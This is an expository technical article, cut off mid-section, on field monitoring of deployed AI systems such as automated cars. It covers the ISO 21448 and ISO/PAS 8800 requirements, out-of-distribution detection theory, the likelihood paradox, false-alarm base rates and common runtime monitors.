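# Field monitoring of deployed AI systems for safety anomalies and out-of-distribution inputs

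## What field monitoring is and what it looks for

Field monitoring means watching an AI system in use after release to find unsafe behaviour and changed conditions. It applies to cars that steer themselves, aircraft functions, medical software and online services. An on-board monitor is a check that runs on the device beside the AI model and can act within the time the task allows, which in a car may be a fraction of a second. Off-board monitoring happens elsewhere and usually later, when analysts go through logs and reports from many devices or users. The practical questions are how much of the danger a monitoring scheme catches, how soon it does so, and how many false alarms it raises.

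### Why testing before release is not enough

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose a carmaker wants to show, by road testing alone, that a system causes harm no more often than some acceptable rate A per kilometre. If harmful events occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of driving a distance τ at rate A without a single event is e^(−Aτ). The tester chooses a small probability α of passing, by luck, a system that is in truth too dangerous, sets e^(−Aτ) equal to α, and solves for the distance:

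τ = −ln(α) / A

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from an annex to ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles. With α at 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the test cars must drive about three times the distance over which one harmful event would be acceptable, without any such event. That is 300,000 km if the acceptable rate is one event per 100,000 km, and 300 million km if it is one per 100 million km. If an event occurs, the test fails, and the tester may not keep driving to lower the measured rate, because extending the test raises the chance of passing by luck above α.

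Such distances can be manageable for driver assistance, where the driver remains in charge. Betschinske and colleagues note that the same derivation gives an unattainable target for higher levels of automation. They also assessed ten ways of shortening the test and found that all had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) call this problem the "approval trap" in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the safety work behind a BMW system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, while the driver may look away from the road. They address the problem by building the system from redundant parts and testing the parts. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, radar and lidar, a laser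 rangefinder) detect the person. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Combining these counts gives a failure probability of about 1.1 in 100,000 for the whole system. Testing only the system as a whole would require about 100,000 successful stops, with no failure, to reach the same estimate. This hundredfold saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently of one another. Snow that covers all three would break that assumption, and data from the road are the natural way to check how often that happens.

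It is also hard to know what to test. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can fully specify the operating conditions of a road vehicle. A description of one intersection might list lanes, lights, signs and road users, but a camera-based system also depends on illumination, weather, colour and texture, and at the level of pixels the combinations are practically infinite. Any dataset therefore has gaps. The missing cases tend to be rare ones, which can matter as much as common ones if the harm is severe enough.

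Conditions also change as seasons pass, sensors age, and people wear new clothes and ride new kinds of vehicle. Werling and colleagues add that automated cars may alter the traffic around them. The constant rate in the formula above therefore describes only the past, and even a perfect test would go out of date.

### Functional insufficiency, and what the standards require

Many of the hazards that remain after testing involve no broken part. Carmakers have long had a standard for failing hardware and defective software, ISO 26262, which assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448, which addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", covers cases in which that assumption is false. Its central term is functional insufficiency.

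A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in a system that works exactly as its makers built it. ISO (2022) distinguishes two sources. The specification may be incomplete, as when nobody listed an uncommon road sign and the system cannot process it. Or the technology may not be good enough, as when a sensor's range is too short. Either shortfall can have no effect for years, until a circumstance in the world, called a triggering condition, turns it into hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign and its location led to the misreading.

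A weakness in a model does not always create danger when it is triggered. Abrecht and colleagues consider a car that meets an unfamiliar sign ordering it to stop. If the model fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If the model confuses it with another sign that also means stop, the output is wrong but the car still behaves correctly. Field monitoring has to deal with both cases, so it cannot treat every model error as a hazard.

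Clause 13 of ISO 21448, added in the 2022 edition, covers the operation phase, after end users have the function switched on. Its headings include topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the clause requires the manufacturer to define a field monitoring process, which includes checking whether the estimate of residual risk made at release was accurate. Abrecht and colleagues read it the same way and add that the process also looks for new risks that arise as the context changes. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on how errors arise in AI-based driving, the manufacturer's findings at this stage go back into the design process.

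ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both older standards to deal with AI components in particular. Its clause 14, on measures during operation, covers planning, field data collection, evaluation of field risk and countermeasures, followed by re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment of the model. It also provides for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, the structured case that the system is safe. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the practical demands as defined processes for continuous monitoring, a response ready for unacceptable risks, and fresh approval of any modified AI system before it returns to the road.

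ISO/PAS 8800 is less specific about how good the monitoring must be. Its introduction says that AI applications vary too much, and the field moves too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. It offers principles for the argument that each project must make for itself. This appears to leave developers to decide and justify how many dangerous events a monitor may miss. The text published by BSI, the British standards body, says that field monitoring by AI outside the vehicle can affect safety indirectly, but the document does not cover the development of such outside elements. A carmaker that uses AI to sift its fleet's logs can follow guidance specific to that kind of tool, or use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference where no such guidance exists.

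### The monitoring loop

In operation, these requirements form a loop that begins on the device. A monitor flags an event and starts a fallback, which is the system's response to a rejected input, such as slowing down, stopping, or handing over to a person. Who carries out the fallback depends on the level of automation. In a driver-assistance system, the driver does. In a system like BMW's, a user who must be ready to take over does. More highly automated vehicles have to carry it out without a person.

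Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, wrote illustrative requirements for a component that checks whether a car is on a road where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. The component computes a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score drops below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds. In that state, the car alerts the driver and slows down in a controlled way. These figures are a proof of concept, not measurements from a product.

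Next the device logs the event and sends the record to the manufacturer. What it should log depends on the assumptions in the safety argument. The University of York's *2.6.1 Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance for robotics and autonomous systems, recommends reviewing those assumptions and monitoring any that could become false in use. For example, if a camera needs a minimum level of light, the device should record the light level. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also want the system to log any violation of its safety requirements, since one violation can undermine the safety argument used to justify its release.

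Off the device, analysts look for patterns that no single vehicle could reveal. Werling and colleagues describe a team that analyses, around the clock, every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. In this manoeuvre, a car that cannot continue its trip brings itself into a safer state, typically a stop. Analysts can learn little from one such stop, but an unexpected cluster on one stretch of road suggests a triggering condition there. Criteria set in advance then require an immediate shutdown of the function in that area.

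The manufacturer must also revisit its risk estimate. If the estimate at release implied ten such manoeuvres per million kilometres and the fleet records forty, either the estimate was wrong or conditions have changed, and the safety argument needs rework in both cases. The manufacturer then has to make a change. Withdrawing permission to operate on one road can take effect almost at once. Repairing the model takes longer because it requires new data, training, tests and approval, after which the repaired system is deployed and monitoring starts again. Werling and colleagues report that the BMW system operates within expected norms, but they give no counts to support this.

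This arrangement is weakest at the first step, because an event that no monitor flags starts no fallback and may leave no record unless a crash or a complaint brings it to light. In an example from the Qualcomm paper, a car is travelling on an ordinary road that runs close to a motorway and looks like one. The component that should have raised the alarm wrongly places the car on the motorway, so the system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts.

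### A map of the inputs

Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers have separately defined what a monitor should look for, and their terms overlap in confusing ways. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) brings their answers together by defining three regions within the set of all possible inputs, such as all the images a camera could deliver.

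The operational design domain (ODD), a term from safety engineering, is the written set of conditions for which developers designed a system, such as road type, weather, time of day, and speed, or, for an aircraft, the permitted approach path to the runway. These conditions mostly describe the outside world rather than pixels. On the map, the ODD is the set of images that meet them.

In statistical terms, a training dataset is a finite sample from a source called the training distribution, which makes some kinds of image likely and others very unlikely. Inputs that could plausibly have come from that source are in-distribution, and inputs unlike them are out-of-distribution (OOD).

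A model scope is the set of all inputs on which a particular model gives a correct answer. Two models trained on the same data will have different scopes. Nobody can draw the boundary of a model scope in practice, because that would require the ground truth (the correct answer) for every possible input. It is still the region that matters most for safety, because the model by definition errs on any input outside it (out of model scope, or OMS).

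From these regions Dario and colleagues derive three kinds of threat:

- ODD violations are inputs from conditions in which the system should not be operating at all.
- OOD threats are inputs that comply with the ODD but differ from the training data. The system ought to handle them, and nobody knows whether it will.
- In-distribution errors are familiar inputs on which the model fails anyway. Adversarial attacks, tiny malicious changes to an image that people do not notice, are one known cause, but often there is no visible reason.

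The first two are threats but not yet failures, because a model may still answer correctly on an input quite unlike its training data. A monitor that rejects every unfamiliar input will therefore discard some good answers, and it will miss errors on familiar inputs.

The map is also a simplification. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution wholly inside the ODD because, they argue, developers should collect data to represent the ODD they have specified. But when they tested the scheme on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset lay inside the stated ODD, and they had to discard the rest. They also place the model scope inside the ODD. A model can be right on inputs outside the ODD, but they leave those cases aside because nobody should be feeding it such inputs.

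Each threat needs a different monitor. Checking the ODD mostly means applying rules to additional sensor data, such as satellite position or altitude, and engineers can verify and certify such rules. A monitor for OOD inputs compares the incoming data with statistics of the training data before the model runs. A monitor for in-distribution errors must examine the model's internal signals or output for signs that a particular answer is wrong. Dario and colleagues insist on separating these last two, because an odd internal signal could mean either that the input was strange or that the model misread an ordinary one. By their criterion, most methods published as "OOD detectors" are monitors of model scope.

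### One traffic sign in three places

Hodge and colleagues give the example of a component that recognises traffic signs in a car built for the European market.

Suppose the car's camera delivers an image of a Chinese sign. If the car is in China, where the developers never meant it to drive, this is an ODD violation. More training on European signs would not help, and the sensible response is to keep the function from operating there, which a position check can do. A position check would not catch a Chinese sign hung as decoration outside a restaurant in Lyon, where the car is inside its permitted area but the image is still unfamiliar. Whether that case counts as an ODD violation depends on whether the developers defined the ODD by places or by image content, and Dario and colleagues find both practices in the literature.

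A genuine European sign may be so rare that only a few training images contain it. A car that meets one is where it should be and ought to obey the sign. Hodge and colleagues attribute this case to insufficient data, and on the map of Dario and colleagues it is an OOD threat. The remedy is to collect more examples, and a fleet that logs unfamiliar signs is a good way to find them. The boundary is blurred, however, because the sign did occur in the training data, and somebody has to choose the threshold for how rare is too rare.

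Finally, a model can fail to learn a common sign even with plenty of training images of it. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers tune the training settings for the best overall score, and the model that achieves it may still fail on one sign. Because the sign is familiar, comparing the input with the training data gives no warning. The fault is in the model, and more of the same data may not fix it.

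Hodge and colleagues deliberately define "out-of-distribution" broadly enough to cover all three signs, whereas Dario and colleagues would apply it only to the rare one. A claim that a monitor "detects OOD inputs" can therefore mean different things, so it helps to check which signs the test included. The narrow sense is more useful here because it keeps an unfamiliar input distinct from a wrong answer.

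### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Inputs can differ from the training data in appearance or in content. A covariate shift is a change in appearance. Hodge and colleagues define it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a stop sign at dusk is still a stop sign, but its image is darker than the daytime images a model was trained on. The cause may be the environment, such as heavier fog than anyone planned for, or the equipment, such as a blurred camera or a mounting that has started to vibrate. It may also be a software error, such as sending Fahrenheit readings to a module that expects Celsius. Or the training sample may have been unrepresentative from the start, because some situations are too dangerous or expensive to record.

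A semantic shift is a change in content: a new class of object, a known object with new attributes, or familiar objects in an unusual combination. A newly introduced road sign is a simple example. A classifier with a fixed list of signs cannot correctly identify one that is not on the list, whereas under a covariate shift the right answer is still one the model can give, and a robust model may find it. Semantic shifts are also harder to detect. Simple measures such as brightness and saturation can reveal that an image is too dark, but recognising new content requires a method that can interpret the image.

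A shift can also do harm without producing any strange inputs. Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of daytime images and 1% of dusk images, and its training data included plenty of both. If dusk makes up 10% of driving, the overall error rate is 0.19%. If customers' habits change and dusk rises to 30%, the rate nearly doubles to 0.37%. The images are all still of a familiar kind, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not flag them. The change appears only in statistics over many trips, such as a different mix of driving hours or a slow rise in the number of fallbacks.

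## What theory says a monitor can and cannot detect

Most monitors turn each input into a single number and raise an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. This is a hypothesis test of whether the input x came from the familiar source, which has probability density P_I(x), or from an unfamiliar source, which has density P_O(x). Density is probability per unit of space, so it is higher where inputs are more concentrated. The monitor can miss an unfamiliar input or raise a false alarm on a familiar one, and moving the threshold makes one of these errors less common but the other more common.

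A developer who knew both densities could build the best possible monitor by flagging inputs with a high ratio r(x) = P_O(x) / P_I(x). By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this catches the most unfamiliar inputs at any given rate of false alarms. Suppose the input is a single measurement, where familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio rises with x, so the best monitor flags large values. A threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms and catches 64% of the unfamiliar values. Catching 95% requires lowering the threshold to 0.36, which raises false alarms to 36%. Because the two curves overlap, no other score can do better.

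Researchers often sum up a monitor's performance over all thresholds in one number, the AUROC. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect monitor gets 1, and the best monitor in this example gets 0.92.

In practice the developer has plenty of data from the familiar source but usually none from the unfamiliar one, and so has to guess P_O. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly across the whole space, P_O is constant and the best strategy is to flag inputs with a low P_I. The unfamiliar inputs in the bell-curve example are not spread evenly. There, a monitor that flags low P_I flags inputs below −1.96 or above 1.96, and at a 5% false alarm rate it catches only 52%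 of unfamiliar inputs.

### When detection can be learned

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, examines whether enough familiar data can make up for the lack of unfamiliar data in training. A learning method receives n labelled examples, all from the familiar source, but in use an unknown share α of the inputs is unfamiliar. The method must choose a rule from a fixed set, such as all the functions a given neural network can compute. The rule must classify familiar inputs and flag unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if a single method gets as close as desired to the best rule in the set as n grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

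If every possible pair is under consideration, detection is not learnable for any set of rules that offers a real choice. The obstacle is overlap. Take the simplest case, with one familiar class, and suppose that both sources can produce the same foggy image. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and a rule that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, but no rule achieves both. Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that any learnable problem must meet:

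min R_α = (1 − α) · min R_in + α · min R_out

Here R_in and R_out are a rule's average losses on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, R_α is its loss on the mixture, and each minimum is over the rules in the set. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the right-hand side can be zero while the left-hand side is not. The best compromise then depends on α and on the unfamiliar source, and the training data contain no information about either.

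Detection may not be learnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. In ordinary classification, learning is guaranteed if the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility, and neural networks generally do. Fang and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails for detection, under mild conditions on the set of rules. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the result and disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper that a finite VC dimension would suffice whenever the set contains a perfect rule. In their counterexample, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the perfect rule accepts all but one of them, but no finite sample reveals which one. They also show that no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all non-overlapping pairs of familiar and unfamiliar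 distributions, where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, that limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

Detection becomes possible again when the developer can assume something about where unfamiliar inputs lie. The simplest assumption is that every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The developer draws a ball of radius τ around each training example, and the monitor accepts only inputs that fall inside a ball. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as the balls cover more of the familiar region. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for this and other assumptions. "Succeeds eventually" means that the method reaches any desired accuracy with enough data, although it may be impossible to know beforehand how much is needed.

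| Assumption | Succeeds eventually? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one source's density changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and a familiar region without dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
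| As above, with no probability concentrated on the region's edge | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection can be learned. For fully connected neural networks and non-overlapping sources, a large enough network can learn detection exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits, so the guarantee is of little practical use. A more useful result is that, when the list of familiar sources is finite, detection is learnable if and only if, for each familiar source, a single rule comes close to the best possible result both on that source and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany it. A developer with one product and a short list of hazards might meet that condition.

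The hardest case is an unfamiliar input that resembles familiar ones in content or style, such as a rare road sign among common ones. Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether such inputs can be detected. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

### What a classifier's features and confidence measure

Many detectors reuse the system's existing classifier. Some measure how far an input's features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, lie from those of the training data. Others measure the classifier's confidence in its answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measurement shows whether an input came from a different source, because a classifier learns only what helps it separate the classes it knows. If it has learned to tell cats from dogs by a few features,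 and an aeroplane has one of them, it may confidently call the aeroplane a cat.

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. For larger models, they trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real monitor would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with the largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of images. They call that shortfall irreducible, but because the classifier was linear, the result strictly limits only linear detectors.

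A classifier's confidence can be low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. A familiar photograph that contains several objects may leave the classifier unsure which one to name. Pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the training classes, produced the same range of confidence as familiar images. Across 14 models, with thresholds set to give 5% false alarms, detectors based on confidence missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average.

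Two common fixes have drawbacks. The first adds an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The model then flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The second trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. This improved detection on most tests with new classes, but cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

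The best reply to this critique is that a safety monitor does not need to detect whether an input is unfamiliar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had already argued that researchers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they discard. By that standard, rejecting a crowded photograph can be sensible, because a classifier is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low. The reply does not resolve the case of the dog that the classifier labels a cat with high confidence, because the monitor misses an error by either standard.

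### The likelihood paradox

A developer could instead model the inputs directly. A generative model learns an estimate of P_I from the training images, and the density it assigns to a new image is that image's likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that unfamiliar images can get higher likelihoods than the training images, even though one would expect them to get low ones.

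Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density, was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested on images of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. It assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, and the photographs averaged 3.46. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap corresponds to a density about 2^3,300 times higher for the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow made no difference. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign the photographs a higher likelihood.

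Differences in variance explain part of this. If a model has learned a bell curve centred on 0 with variance σ², the log-likelihood it assigns to a value x is a constant minus x²/(2σ²). The average over data with mean 0 and variance v is the same constant minus v/(2σ²), so data that vary less score higher. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate version of this result for a simplified Glow. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. Fading the images towards grey raised their likelihood, as the formula implies, and images of a single colour scored highest.

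This is a problem for a field monitor, because fog or a dirty lens also makes an image smoother. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports the same pattern in recordings of brain activity. The more a distortion smoothed the signal, the higher the likelihood the model assigned to it, and segments with completely flat channels also scored high.

Researchers disagree about the deeper cause. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, pointed to the difference between density and probability. In a bell curve with 3,072 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away because there is far more space at that distance. Their test therefore flags inputs with unusually high or unusually low likelihood, and it detected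 several of the difficult collections. Other researchers blame errors in the estimated density, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) recounts.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) addresses the related puzzle of why these models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign such high likelihoods. Probability is density times volume, so a region can have very high density and almost no probability if it is thin enough. By the paper's formulas, a cluster can hold a millionth of the total probability and still have ten times the peak density of the main cluster. Simple images vary in fewer ways and so occupy thinner regions. The paper's detector accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the surrounding region is not too thin. It matched or beat other methods that used the same models.

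The preference for simplicity may extend beyond any one kind of model. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found it in several very different networks, although one fitted the pattern poorly. Even a network they trained on a single complicated photograph ranked simple images as more probable, in nearly the same order as a network trained on the full collection. They suggest that many remedies work by partly cancelling this preference, without measuring familiarity any better.

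Even a perfect density model would not guarantee anomaly detection. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density depends on how the data are encoded. If an engineer records brightness on a logarithmic scale, the images contain the same information, but some values move closer together and others further apart, so the images' densities change and their ranking by density can reverse. In one possible encoding, every input has the same density, so low density cannot identify anomalies. Re-encoding does not affect the ratio r(x), because it changes both densities by the same factor, but the ratio still requires knowledge of the unfamiliar source.

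Järve and colleagues therefore looked for a better encoding, fitting a density model to a classifier's features instead of to pixels. Its results were competitive with the leading detectors, with an AUROC of 0.869 when CIFAR-10 was the familiar collection and the similar CIFAR-100 was the unfamiliar one. However, such a model lacks whatever the classifier failed to learn. Li and colleagues tested a simpler feature model and found that fitting the familiar data more closely made detection worse.

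### Why most alarms are false

Even a monitor with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous errors are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 causes a dangerous error, and a monitor catches 95% of these while raising a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Out of a million inputs, 100 cause dangerous errors and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 49,995 false alarms on the other 999,900. That makes 50,090 alarms, of which about 1 in 530 is real. In general, if π is the share of dangerous inputs, d the share of them that the monitor catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

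share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The example also illustrates three measures of a monitor, assuming the model is right on all the other inputs. The safety gain is the share of all inputs on which the model errs and the monitor rejects the result, here 95 in a million. The residual hazard is the share on which the model errs and the monitor lets the result through, here 5 in a million. The availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects the result, here almost 5%. With a camera that delivers ten images a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every two seconds.

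Catching more of the dangerous inputs barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even with perfect detection, about 1 alarm in 500 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

A monitor can get closer to that by combining several frames. Suppose a hazard lasts for three frames, 1 group of three in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor's errors are independent from frame to frame. The developer can then choose how many of the three frames must raise an alarm:

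| Rule | Dangerous cases caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame alone | 95% | 5% | 1 in 530 |
| At least two of three | 99.3% | 0.73% | 1 in 74 |
| All three | 85.7% | 0.0125% | 2 in 5 |

Waiting for a third frame also takes time. At ten frames a second, it arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 120 km/h travels almost 7 metres in that time.

The assumption of independence is usually too optimistic, because successive frames show nearly the same scene. An odd billboard that sets off the monitor in one frame will probably do so in the next. If a fifth of the false alarms persist in this way, 1% of harmless groups trigger an alarm in every frame. About 10,000 false alarms per million groups then remain however many frames the developer requires, compared with at most 100 real ones, so at most about 1 alarm in 100 can be real.

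Misses also tend to persist from frame to frame. If the classifier confidently mistakes a dog for a cat, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. If 3% of dangerous cases look normal to the monitor in every frame, no way of combining its alarms can catch more than 97% of them. More elaborate sequential tests, which accumulate evidence over a stream of data, have the same limit. Adding a different sensor may help more than adding frames from the same camera, if the sensor and the camera do not fail together.

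### What a restricted domain and known hazards change

The impossibility results concern monitors that must handle almost any unfamiliar input. A practical monitor can have a narrower task, because rule-based checks of the operational design domain (ODD) already exclude many inputs.

Known hazards help because they supply examples of the unfamiliar source. A developer who has recorded heavy spray, glare and blocked lenses can estimate the ratio r(x) for those conditions and measure how much they overlap with normal driving. Fang and colleagues leave training on such examples out of their theory, but note that methods with access to them perform much better. The benefit may not extend to hazards that differ from the examples, as the case of the hamsters and mice shows.

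A developer who knows where hazards occur can also raise the base rate by monitoring only those places. Suppose glare causes a dangerous error in 1 in 100 inputs at tunnel exits, and the developer runs a glare monitor only there. With the same 95% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate, about 1 alarm in 6 is real. That may be acceptable if the fallback is to slow down slightly, but perhaps not if it is an emergency stop.

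None of this covers a hazard that nobody listed and that the monitor cannot distinguish from ordinary driving. A wider operational design domain (ODD) leaves more room for such hazards, and Hodge and colleagues note that the ODD of a car designed to drive itself anywhere is the whole world.

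## On-board monitors and their results on fixed datasets

The main families of on-board monitor differ in what they examine: other sensors, the raw input, the model's internal signals or its output.

### Rules and image properties

The simplest monitor compares sensor readings with the operational design domain (ODD). Dario and colleagues built one for their runway detector. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Its roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees of zero, and its pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors can supply all six values, and the monitor rejects the image if any is out of range. Such rules cover only what the sensors measure. The ODD also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor could not check this because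 the dataset had no weather records.

Fog does leave traces in the image itself. A second monitor therefore computes four properties of each image: its brightness, its saturation (how strong the colours are), its entropy and its amount of edges. Entropy measures how varied the pixels are. If p_k is the share of pixels with brightness level k, then

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, and one that uses 256 grey levels equally has an entropy of 8 bits. Fog tends to lower entropy by narrowing the range of brightness, and blur removes edges.

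To set the limits, Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the distribution of each property over the training images and marked off the extremes, for instance the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects any image with at least one property beyond its limits. If the limits cut off 1% at each end of each of the four distributions, the monitor should reject at most 8% of images like those in the training set. Because it checks each property separately, it can miss an unusual combination, such as a dark image with as many edges as a bright one. A truck parked on the runway would probably not push any of the four properties beyond its limits.

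### Confidence and energy

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

A common baseline monitor rejects an image if the largest of these probabilities is below a threshold. An energy monitor uses the same logits but computes

E = −log Σ_j e^(z_j)

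and rejects the image if the energy is too high.

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0.1 for an image. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21. The top probability is 7.39 / 11.21, or 0.66, and the energy is −log 11.21, or about −2.4. If a second image gives logits of 4, 3 and 2.1, each exponential is 7.39 times as large. That factor cancels out of the probabilities, so the top one is still 0.66, but the energy is now about −4.4. An energy monitor with a threshold of −3 would accept the second image and reject the first, while a confidence monitor would give both the same score. The energy score is useful only if the network tends to produce larger logits for familiar images, which needs to be tested for each model.

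Both scores take almost no computation. Several methods change the activations in the last hidden layer before the logits are computed, to improve the scores. For example, ReAct clips unusually large activations, and ASH removes some activations and rescales the rest.

### Distances and boxes

A monitor can also use the features in the last hidden layer directly. For each class c, the developer computes the average feature vector μ_c of the training images. The developer also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around these averages. For a new image with features φ(x), the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

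d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The monitor rejects the image if even the nearest class is too far away. The matrix Σ⁻¹ converts distances into standard deviations. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A point 2 units from the average along the more variable feature is one standard deviation away, so d is 1. A point 2 units away along the other feature is four standard deviations away, so d is 16. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) uses a newer version called Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances.

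The Mahalanobis distance works best if each class forms a single rounded cloud in feature space. A nearest-neighbour monitor does not assume this. It measures the distance in feature space from the new image to the k-th closest training image. It needs much more memory, however. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1.2 million training images. With 2,048 features per image at four bytes each, storing the features takes about 10 gigabytes. The class averages and the single matrix for the Mahalanobis distance take about 25 megabytes.

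A box monitor needs even less computation. For each class, the developer records the lowest and highest value of every feature over the training images, and these ranges form a box. The monitor rejects an image if its features fall outside the box for the class the model chose. For example, if two features of correctly classified cats range from 0.2 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 1.6, the monitor rejects an image labelled "cat" with features 0.5 and 2.0, because 2.0 is outside the second range. The developer can also split a class into clusters and give each its own smaller box, so that the monitor rejects images whose features fall in the empty space between clusters.

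A single unusual training image can make a box too large. If the limits had also been set using a misclassified cat image with features 0.5 and 2.4, the monitor would have accepted the image above. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out training images that the model misclassifies. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images, but some of these were far from the rest of their class. Across all their tests, leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors the box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in the proportion of false alarms.

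### Ensembles, conformal prediction and consistency over time

Several networks trained separately for the same task should mostly agree on familiar images and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. One measure of disagreement among M networks is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions:

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

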